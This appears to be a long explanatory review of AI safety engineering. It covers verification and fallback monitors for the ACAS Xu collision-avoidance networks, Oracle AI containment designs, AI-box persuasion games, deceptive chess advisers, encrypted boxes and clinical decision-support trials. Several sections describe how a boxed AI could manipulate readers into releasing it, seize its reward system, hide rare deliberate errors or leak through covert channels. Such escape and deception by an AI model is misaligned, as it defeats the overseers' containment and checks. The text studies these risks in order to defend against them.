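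In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this kind of analysis by working backwards from collisions, and found the compressed network unsafe. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues extended the well-known single-output tests to whole encounters, which they found challenging to analyse. Slides by Cofer (2023) report that a check of a collision-avoidance network found cases where the aircraft did not turn away from an intruder at the minimum distance. Later research has turned to proofs with no time limit, as in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer.

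These early results show that checking a network against a list of sensible properties can miss the failure that matters most. They concern research networks and are not evidence against the table-based ACAS Xu, for which the European standards body EUROCAE published performance standards in December 2020.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who cannot prove that a controller is safe can keep a simpler, verified one ready to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. The unverified controller performs well and flies the aircraft most of the time. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and applies a rule for switching to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the aircraft.

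The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. Suppose a drone and another aircraft fly straight at each other, both at 100 m/s, and the fallback is a strong turn that must open a sideways gap of 150 m. The turn takes about 7.6 seconds, during which the aircraft come about 1.5 km closer. If the monitor checks once a second, it has to switch when they are about 1.7 km apart. If it switched at 1 km, the fallback would fail even if engineers had verified it carefully.

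If the monitor cannot measure the intruder's speed and has to allow for 300 m/s, the switching distance doubles to about 3.4 km. The fallback will then take over in many encounters with slow aircraft that the better controller could have resolved with a gentler turn or no turn. The architecture's main performance drawback is that designers who know less have to switch earlier and so get less use from the better controller.

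The calculation also assumes the intruder flies straight. If it turned at the same rate towards the same side, the gap would never open, and no switching distance would be safe. The designers therefore need a model of how everything nearby can move. They also need an action they know is safe, which is harder to find with several intruders because turning away from one may mean turning towards another.

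Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, set out three claims that engineers must support when they add AI to a controller in this way:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its permitted range and switches before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The older controller can avoid an unsafe state from the moment it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the older controller to fail.

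For example, the third claim would be false if the AI and the fallback ran on the same computer and the AI could use up all the memory. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the arrangement suits processes that change slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

### Keeping part of the table as a fallback

Mathieu Damour and colleagues applied a similar idea to ACAS Xu in 2021, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They kept the parts of the table that the networks failed to reproduce and called them a "safety net". The design does not wait for the aircraft to approach danger. It chooses between network and table according to the current inputs, in three steps:

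1. Before any flight, engineers divide the possible situations into small boxes, with entries of the table at the corners.
2. For each box, verification software tries to prove that the network can only output advisories that the table also allows there.
3. In flight, a conventional program finds the box that matches the current situation. It uses the network if the proof succeeded for that box, and the stored part of the table if it did not.

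If the proofs and the surrounding code are correct, the method avoids the timing problem because a wrong advisory from the network never reaches the aircraft, and the fallback never has to recover from one.

Damour and colleagues tested the design with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast verification tool settled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, and slower tools needed another 48 to 63 hours for the rest. With the networks from the earlier research, the list of failed boxes took up 974 kB. At 24 bytes a box, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. With networks the team trained, the list took up about 4 kB, or 0.06% of the boxes.

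The fallback may be needed more often in flight than these percentages suggest. Some boxes are more likely to come up than others, and the difficult ones were mostly in areas where the system orders a turn. The fallback might never run in an ordinary flight with no other aircraft nearby, but it could run every few seconds in a close encounter.

Fixing the speeds also made the problem much smaller. If the speeds could vary, there would be about 37 million boxes, 121 times as many. The slower tools would need eight to ten months to check them if each box took as long on average. Memory use also grows. Boniol and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis in which a hybrid version with only one input fixed needed about 65 MB, compared with 944 MB for each full table. That is still a saving of about 93%, but the fallback takes up nearly all of the 65 MB, because the networks for one table need only 0.5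 MB.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) looks for the smallest combination of network and retained table by varying the depth and width of the networks and the form of their outputs. A larger network can be worthwhile if it fails in fewer boxes. The study covers horizontal and vertical advisories and includes the first version of the design that other researchers can reproduce from public material.

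### A smaller exact copy without AI

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables into a binary decision diagram instead of a network. They wrote each situation as a string of 30 bits and built the diagram from yes-or-no questions about those bits. Branches that would continue in the same way share one continuation, which saves a lot of space because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory. The diagram gives the same advisory as the table for every entry.

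| Version | Memory for one of the five tables | Same advisories as the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 944 MB | Yes |
| Networks alone | 0.5 MB | No |
| Networks with part of the table | At least 65 MB | Yes |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | Yes |

Together, the five diagrams need about 12 MB, a tenth of the limit that Julian and colleagues gave for older aircraft computers. They were also faster than the networks on average. On one small computer, a decision took 7 microseconds with a diagram and 514 with a network.

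However, the diagrams store only the winning advisory, while the networks output a score for each of the five. ACAS Xu combines these scores to handle several intruders at once, so the diagrams work for only one. It also uses the scores to weigh an intruder's possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain. Adding the scores would make the diagrams considerably larger, a problem Boniol and colleagues have not solved. There is therefore still a case for networks, though a weaker one than in 2018.

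With an exact copy, researchers can also check the table itself. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten Reluplex properties on the diagrams, and several failed for some of the tables. They see this as a conflict between the networks and the system the networks were supposed to copy, but most of the failures are less serious than that. One property requires "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left, and Katz and colleagues tested it only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". It holds in the table for that advisory and fails in tables where the aircraft is already turning right, when a strong turn might not be necessary. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict", but the diagrams contain no scores, so Boniol and colleagues cannot have run the same test.

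The failures still raise the question, posed by Boniol and colleagues, of which is correct when a sensible written rule and the table disagree. Engineers have to decide, because verification can only detect the disagreement.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

Aviation software standards call for engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers can do this for a switching program, but not for the learned numbers in a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel conclude in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* that several key aspects of machine learning are incompatible with the existing standards.

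The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance for AI that assists people (Level 1) and later added guidance for AI that works with people as a team (Level 2). It also issued a special condition that requires applicants to use the Level 1 guidance. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based international standards body, are developing an industry standard through a joint working group. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) wrote a safety argument for the hybrid ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* before the group had published anything, and warned that parts of the argument might have to change. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described its design in terms of the group's framework and EASA's requirements. The network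 version remained a research design.

The hybrid design suits this approach unusually well because the table states the correct output for every situation it covers. In the safety argument, the designers can treat the table as the requirement and prove that the combined system meets it. *DEEL AI Certification workgroup* (Pagetti 2022), a set of slides by one of the designers, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason. The slides' second case, a network that recognises railway signals, has no such table, so its developers have to collect representative images and estimate how often the network will be wrong. Success with ACAS Xu would therefore provide little evidence about how to certify a network that interprets camera images.

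### Can AI help without becoming safety-critical?

Winther and Fredriksen argue that AI can benefit a dangerous system without itself becoming safety-critical. They advise leaving safety to a separate, conventional part and using AI for everything else. For example, AI can make adaptive cruise control smoother, while a simple program with radar prevents collisions. If the AI behaves badly, the safety function stops the car, which makes the car unreliable but not dangerous.

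ACAS Xu is a poor example of this, because avoiding collisions is the safety function. In the hybrid design, the network's output goes to the aircraft unchecked whenever the proof for that box succeeded. A wrong advisory could cause an accident, so the network is safety-critical, and the protection comes from verifying it beforehand. The network also can't improve on the table, because the proof allows only advisories that the table contains. The network can save memory, but the decision diagrams save more where they can be used.

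The argument works better for tasks above the safety function. An AI could save fuel by choosing the most efficient altitude, while the ordinary ACAS Xu table keeps the aircraft away from others. If the choice is poor, the airline wastes fuel, so the AI needs much less verification than it would if it were avoiding collisions itself.

Even then, the AI can reduce safety by triggering the safety function too often. Suppose the safety function fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the old controller triggers it once a year, we should expect a failure about once in 1,000 years, but if an AI controller triggers the same safety function once a week, we should expect one about every 19 years. Winther and Fredriksen reduce this problem by adding a monitor that returns control to the old controller before the safety function has to act. However, the monitor may reject unusual actions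 that are better, which limits how much the AI can improve on the old controller.

The separate safety function also has to exist, and it can be expensive. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could stay in their lanes without AI by following a cable in the road, but somebody would have to lay that cable in every road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also favour checking AI from outside rather than trying to make it trustworthy, but they acknowledge that the checker may need AI too, because interpreting images without it is difficult. The second AI then becomes safety-critical, and engineers have to show that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. They add that it is not easy even to specify a correct output for a general-purpose language model that does research or writes letters.

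## Question-answering AI: the Oracle designs

Engineers could check the ACAS Xu networks against a table that gave an approved advisory for nearly every situation. An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It would be asked things like "How do we cure this cancer?", where no such table exists and the person asking may be unable to judge the reply. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses the idea, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is a shorter companion paper. Later proposals such as tool AI and Scientist AI also aim to get useful answers from a system that does not act.

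An AI that only answers questions looked safer than one that acts, for two reasons. An Oracle has no robots or factories, which removes many ways of doing harm. A safe Oracle also seemed easier to define. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to follow different values, but the companion paper argues that they would all agree that a safe Oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. Its designers would therefore not have to write down a whole system of ethics.

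The second reason is weaker than it looks, because most questions have many accurate answers and an Oracle has to pick one. If somebody asked how to shorten hospital waiting lists, "turn away everyone over 80" would be accurate. An Oracle that reliably avoided answers like this would need some of the values its designers had hoped not to have to give it.

### Precautions around the box

The simplest precautions are physical. The companion paper suggests a cage that blocks radio signals, no moving parts under the Oracle's control, and explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. It recommends crude barriers because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but, without limbs, could not break down a wall.

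Designers can also limit the information an Oracle sends or receives. An Oracle that can output only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" sends about 1.6 bits per answer, so it would need many answers to manipulate anybody. A probability given to three digits carries about 10 bits, but it may save some follow-up questions. Resetting the Oracle after each run rules out some long-term plans. Restricting the input probably helps less, because nobody can tell how much a very capable AI could deduce from the question.

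People can then check a sample of the answers, chosen at random after the Oracle has given them. If they check 1,000 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all its answers are wrong. This works only for questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and it gives little protection against rare, deliberate errors. If one answer in a million is deliberately wrong, a sample of 1,000 from that million has a 0.1% chance of including it.

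Another check is to put the same question to several Oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would go undetected only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if they differ enough in design and motivation. Oracles trained on mostly the same data might not differ enough.

The companion paper identifies the Oracle's motivation as the area with the most room for improvement, but motivation is hard to control. Even a rule like "stay in the box" needs a definition of the Oracle that covers the machine, copies of its code, slightly altered copies and other programs that behave the same way. Training the Oracle by reward avoids the need to write such rules, but makes it hard to check what the Oracle has learned.

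The paper concludes that Oracles are "not particularly safe" but still "strictly safer than general AIs", and that several imperfect precautions are better than none.

### Harm through the answers

The central difficulty is that even a perfectly sealed AI can affect the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An answer might contain the design of a useful machine with a hidden flaw, or persuade the reader to give the Oracle more control. People might also come to depend on an Oracle so heavily that they would not dare to switch it off. The last check on an answer is often a human reader, whose judgement the answer can influence.

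Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, tried to show in 2002 how weak this check could be. He played a boxed AI in two games, each against a volunteer gatekeeper who could not imagine any argument persuading them to let it out. Each pair talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping the AI in the box, but both let it out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more games, played for thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two.

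These games suggest that people who feel certain they would refuse can change their minds in one conversation, even when a human makes the arguments. Five games are too few to show how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules also differed from real use, with some favoring the AI and others the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking and could not consult friends, and the person playing the AI decided the result of any test the gatekeeper ran. But the AI won only if the gatekeeper knowingly released it. Accepting a dangerous blueprint did not count as a loss, although with a real Oracle that could be worse than release. Tuxedage later reported further wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, but also found the rules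 lacking and rewrote them.

### The counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to design Oracles that would be safe even if readers could not resist manipulation. They assumed an Oracle of unlimited intelligence, at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it, and a reward for release higher than for any correct answer. Their first design, the counterfactual Oracle, removes the reward for release:

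1. The Oracle outputs an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. In most cases, the system gives the Oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. People read the answer only after that.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

The reward is an indicator times a score:

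R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the answer and F is the quantity it predicts, such as a share price in three months. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The score S must be a proper scoring rule, which means that the best strategy is to report the true expected value. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If p is the probability of an erasure, the expected reward is then:

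p × [−(variance of F given an erasure) − (m − o)²]

where m is the expected value of F given an erasure. The Oracle cannot change the variance or m, because nobody reads the answer when an erasure happens. It can only reduce the last term, which is zero when o = m. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

Suppose that p is 1 in 100 and that scores run from 0 to 1. An accurate answer scores 0.9 on average. A manipulative answer would win the Oracle's release if anybody read it, but it is a poor forecast and scores only 0.1. Their expected rewards are:

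accurate: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009

manipulative: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001

The accurate answer earns nine times as much reward, even though people read 99 answers out of 100. In theory, an erasure rate of one in a million would work just as well, because it would shrink both rewards by the same factor.

The erasure rate matters in practice because the zero reward for a read answer may not be certain. Suppose a released Oracle has probability q of taking over its own reward system and collecting the maximum reward of 1. The manipulative answer would then earn 0.001 + 0.99q, which is more than 0.009 once q exceeds about 0.8%. If half of all answers were erased instead of one in 100, q would have to exceed 80%. A low erasure rate therefore lets people read more answers but leaves a much smaller margin for mistakes. It also slows learning, because only unread answers provide feedback.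 At one in 100, an Oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded answers, and each grade has to wait for the outcome.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the counterfactual Oracle design with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An ordinary Oracle's answer affects the world through its readers, and the state of the world affects the Oracle's reward, so the Oracle can get more reward by changing the world to fit its answer. The counterfactual design always removes one of these two arrows. If nobody reads the answer, it does not affect the world through readers, and if someone does read it, the outcome does not affect the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also concludes that this design removes the incentive to influence the actual world.

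The design suits questions whose outcome an automatic system can measure, such as the height of a river next month. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when nobody has seen the answer. Questions such as "How should we reorganise this hospital?" do not fit, because no automatic system can score the reply.

The design does not limit the length of the output. One erasure can cover many questions, with their scores added together. The Oracle can also choose an outcome and report its probability. One suitable score is 2oF − o², where o is the stated probability and F is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honestly reporting a probability of 80% scores 0.64 on average, while honestly reporting 30% scores 0.09, so the Oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome.

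The safety claim depends on these assumptions:

- The Oracle cannot predict or influence erasures. If it could tell that people would read a particular answer, every answer would earn zero, and it would have no reason to prefer an accurate one.
- Nobody sees an erased answer, and the Oracle cannot manipulate the automatic grader.
- After an erasure, nobody puts the same question to another Oracle. Otherwise the first Oracle might predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.
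- The Oracle's actual aim is to maximise this reward, within the current episode.

The last assumption is probably the hardest to establish for a trained network. The network may have learned some other aim that happened to produce accurate answers in training, and a reward of zero would not remove any reason that aim gave it to manipulate readers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A counterfactual Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong once people read it and react. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, to represent the reactions of investors and customers. A company that would have made 6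 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions, but the predictions people read ended up about 23% below the real profit.

An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn a different answer. For the same company, it would need a prediction o that satisfies o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, which gives o = 10.5. The company would then make exactly 10.5, so the prediction would be accurate, but publishing it would have raised the profit by 75%.

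*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that predictions of future risks should be self-negating. If an Oracle predicts that a flood will kill 200 people, the town can evacuate and prove it wrong. A counterfactual Oracle is useful here because it would still output 200, even though the warning will save those people. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

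*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what the reader believes. The person asking always intended to read the answer, so the condition "if nobody reads this" is false. The alternative is a prediction that stays correct after people have read it. For a probability p, this means:

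P(B | A, answer = p) = p

where B is the event in question and A is the background information. The difficulty is that several values of p may satisfy the equation. Suppose an Oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 95%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 95%. Both answers are accurate, so accuracy gives the Oracle no basis for choosing between them, but its choice largely determines whether the bank survives. The paper therefore turns to Oracles that output a set of values instead of a single one.

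The objection is right for a depositor who wants to know what will happen next. It is weaker for a regulator deciding whether to intervene, because the regulator may want to know how the bank would do if nobody published a forecast.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts the Oracle to a fixed list of answers that its designers believe are safe. The narrowest useful list is "yes" and "no". To allow more answers, the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. An Oracle that would get more reward by escaping then has no answer that would let it escape.

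For example, the list might contain the names of 500 companies, and the question might be which company's shares will do best next week. If the chosen company comes in at rank r out of N, the reward is:

R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

The best company earns the Oracle 1, the 50th about 0.9 and the last 0. The choice carries about 9 bits.

Because people read the answer, they can act on it and grade the result themselves. They can therefore ask questions that no automatic system could score. Suppose a funder asks which of 50 research projects is the most promising. Funding only the recommended project would leave nothing to compare it with, so Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better the recommended one turns out. That judgement can be entirely subjective. The funder has to pay for a second project, and one comparison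 gives only a noisy grade.

Self-fulfilling answers are more of a problem here than in the counterfactual design. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle outputs anything. Suppose that naming a company raises its share price by 2%. If one company would otherwise finish five percentage points ahead of the others, it remains the best answer whichever company the Oracle names. If ten companies would otherwise finish within one point of one another, whichever of them the Oracle names will win, and the Oracle's reward gives its designers no control over which one it picks.

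The safety claim depends on the list being safe, which the designers have to judge. It also requires the reward for each answer to be settled before the next question. Suppose the designers trust any 5-bit message, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two Oracles for half of the answer each. Each half would come from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody would have checked all 1,024 combinations. If people cannot grade the first half until they have read the second, both Oracles could gain by choosing halves that together form a dangerous message. A single Oracle could do the same if its reward covered several questions. The design therefore works best for problems that people can divide into small parts and verify one at a time.

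Even a perfectly chosen list protects mainly against escape. As with the one-bit signal to a power station, the damage depends on what people do with the answer. Answering "yes" may be harmless when the question is about share prices but deadly when it is whether a vaccine is ready to use.

### Chess advice from a stronger player who may be lying

Both designs try to remove the Oracle's reasons to mislead. If they fail, readers may still get something useful from potentially hostile advice. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to study this in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. A program far stronger than either player would advise one of them in a chess game. It would try to make that player either win or lose, and the player would know only the probability of each. Miller and colleagues suggested training the player and both kinds of adviser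 with the methods behind AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Humans could take the player's place later.

The main quantity to measure is the minimum probability of the adviser being friendly at which the player gains by listening. Using untrusted Oracles would look less promising if players ignored the advice whenever this probability was below 40% than if they ignored it only below 20%. To detect the adviser's influence, the player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one.

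Sometimes it makes sense to follow an adviser who is probably hostile. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which, guessing wins 10% of the time. Following the adviser is better if there is more than a 10% chance that the adviser is friendly. A player in a hopeless chess position has similarly little to lose. Miller and colleagues wanted to exclude such cases because they don't test the player's ability to judge advice.

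They also used doors to explain when an adviser can earn trust. Suppose a player opens two doors in turn, with advice before each. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser can prove itself by pointing to the large prize first. A hostile adviser would not copy this, because it would give away the large prize only for a chance to withhold the small one. Now add a trap that works only on the second turn and does harm far greater than the benefit of the large prize. The hostile adviser would give up the prize to lead the player into the trap, so no first suggestion can prove that an adviser is friendly. For the same reason, an Oracle's long record of good answers is weak evidence that it is friendly if a later answer could do more harm than all the earlier ones did good.

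Miller and colleagues acknowledged that such training would not help against an Oracle able to make people act against their own interests. They also warned that success in chess could make AI developers overconfident.

Members of an online forum tried a smaller version with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800–900 and played a chess program that Zane put at 1200–1300. Three advisers rated around 1500–1600 discussed each move with Alex, who knew that only one of them was honest. The game took about two and a half hours.

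Alex won. If the ratings were right, his expected score against the program without advice was only about 9%, so the advice probably helped. He concentrated on judging the suggested moves and avoided risky positions, and he found it easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. But he was 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one, and his caution led him to reject a winning sacrifice that the honest adviser had suggested.

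The dishonest advisers may have made deception look harder than it is. According to *Deception Chess*, they gave mostly good advice in the first half to gain trust, and the program then lost too quickly for one of them to exploit that trust. The same adviser also invented a danger to talk Alex out of a move the adviser thought was strong. Later analysis showed that the danger was real and that the adviser had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

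The second game had a larger gap in skill. The player was new to chess, the advisers were rated about 1900 on the website they used, and the program had an official rating of 1400. The player lost after misunderstanding the move notation, running short of time and following a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, which cost him his queen. The honest adviser had called the capture a horrible blunder, but could not explain long sequences of moves to a beginner.

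These results fit the idea that people lose the ability to judge advice as the gap in skill grows. But two games can't establish it, especially since the second player was confused about notation and might have lost even with three honest advisers. Neither player played a game without advice for comparison, and Zane never organised a third game.

### Cryptographic boxes

A 2010 forum post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed running an AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The aim was to stop leaks through the AI's hardware, such as signals from its cooling fan.

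A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose we encrypt numbers by adding a secret key of 1,000, so that 3 becomes 1,003 and 5 becomes 1,005. Somebody without the key can add them to get 2,008. We then subtract the key twice and get 8, the correct sum. This code is easy to break and works only for addition. Fully homomorphic encryption is far harder to break and supports addition and multiplication, which are enough to build any computation.

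In a cryptographic box, the computer would run every step of the AI's reasoning on encrypted numbers. It would perform the same operations whatever those numbers meant, so the AI could not send a message by varying the computer's workload or timing. The AI's output would look random to anyone without the key. This would close many of the covert channels that worried Lampson, if the encryption and the software around it had no flaws.

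The box does not solve the problem of harmful answers. In the 2010 proposal, a program inside the box tests whether the AI has produced a "certifiably friendly" successor, and only a successor that passes may send a message out. Nobody has such a test, so someone has to decrypt and read the answer, which can still manipulate them. A follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a hostile genie whose messages pass through a filter before anyone reads them. For mathematical answers, the filter could be software that checks a proof.

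The box is also very slow. The best figures come from privacy research, which aims to let a company run a language model on a customer's text without seeing it. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion learned numbers, on a graphics processor. At that rate, a 200-word reply would take about seven hours. Without encryption, a model of this size can easily output 50 tokens a second on modern hardware, so encryption makes it nearly 5,000 times slower. These systems leave the model's learned numbers unencrypted, and encrypting those too would probably slow the model further.

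Reading the question takes time too. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) measured this for a 128-token input on one high-end processor. The new system took about six minutes, 4.5 times faster than an earlier system, THOR, which took 1,652 seconds (about 28 minutes).

The methods are improving quickly. *Cachemir* reports cutting delays by factors of 49 and 67 compared with two earlier systems. But an Oracle useful enough to justify this effort would probably be far larger than Llama-3-8B, and extra hardware does not always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) found that one earlier method ran more slowly on eight graphics processors than on four, because the processors could not exchange data fast enough. Its own method measures the speed of the processors and the links between them to decide how to divide the work.

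## AI advice to doctors

Doctors already use AI systems that, like an Oracle, can only give advice, and US law regulates some of them less strictly for that reason. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" of its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, interprets this exemption.

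### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can check

The current version of the guidance dates from 29 January 2026. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of it, exempt software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood-pressure reading or clinical guidelines.
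3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

For example, the FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a problem in the next 24 hours, it would still be regulated as a device, because the FDA considers clinicians facing urgent decisions unlikely to have time to check the advice. National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance dropped most of the wording that ruled out time-critical software under the third condition, but urgency still counts under the fourth.

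The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the software is for, not on what clinicians do with it. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally require them to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes. A language model also makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because clinicians can learn little from a general description of its training about why it recommended a particular drug. A clinician who has time can still compare the recommendation with a guideline, and clinical trials can measure how well this works in practice.

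### A language model that comments on clinicians' notes

Most patients at Penda Health's primary-care clinics in Nairobi see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a visit's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each time the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but cannot prescribe anything itself. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

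*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the model ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

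After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49.

These are large improvements for a tool that only comments, but there are reasons for caution. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians judged care from the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that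 could easily be chance.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later trial at Penda that focused mainly on patient outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

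Some patients may still benefit a great deal. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial can easily miss such cases when treatment succeeds for 98% of patients anyway. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

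The clinics were also good to begin with. In 2019–2020 Penda had introduced non-AI reminders based on decision trees. Together with other quality measures, these helped raise adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. The decision trees covered only some common conditions, so the language model could still help, but less than it might have at a clinic with no such system.

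### When the model outscores the doctors who consult it

Before the Penda studies, a well-known trial had suggested that doctors might benefit little from a good AI adviser. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as well as their usual resources. That group's median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the physicians without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

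If the physicians had copied the model's best answers, they would have done much better. They may have rejected good answers, or their questions may have produced worse answers than the researchers got. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause, and that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. Written cases also suit a language model, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which details to include.

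*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), by the same group, tested decisions about what to do for a patient. GPT-4 helped more than in the earlier study, raising the scores of 92 physicians by an average of 6.5 percentage points over five cases (uncertainty range 2.7 to 10.2). The larger benefit might be due to the different tasks or to how the researchers scored them.

The benefit also depends on who reads the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased. The doctors who stand to gain most from advice are often less able than specialists to recognise when it is wrong.

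### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

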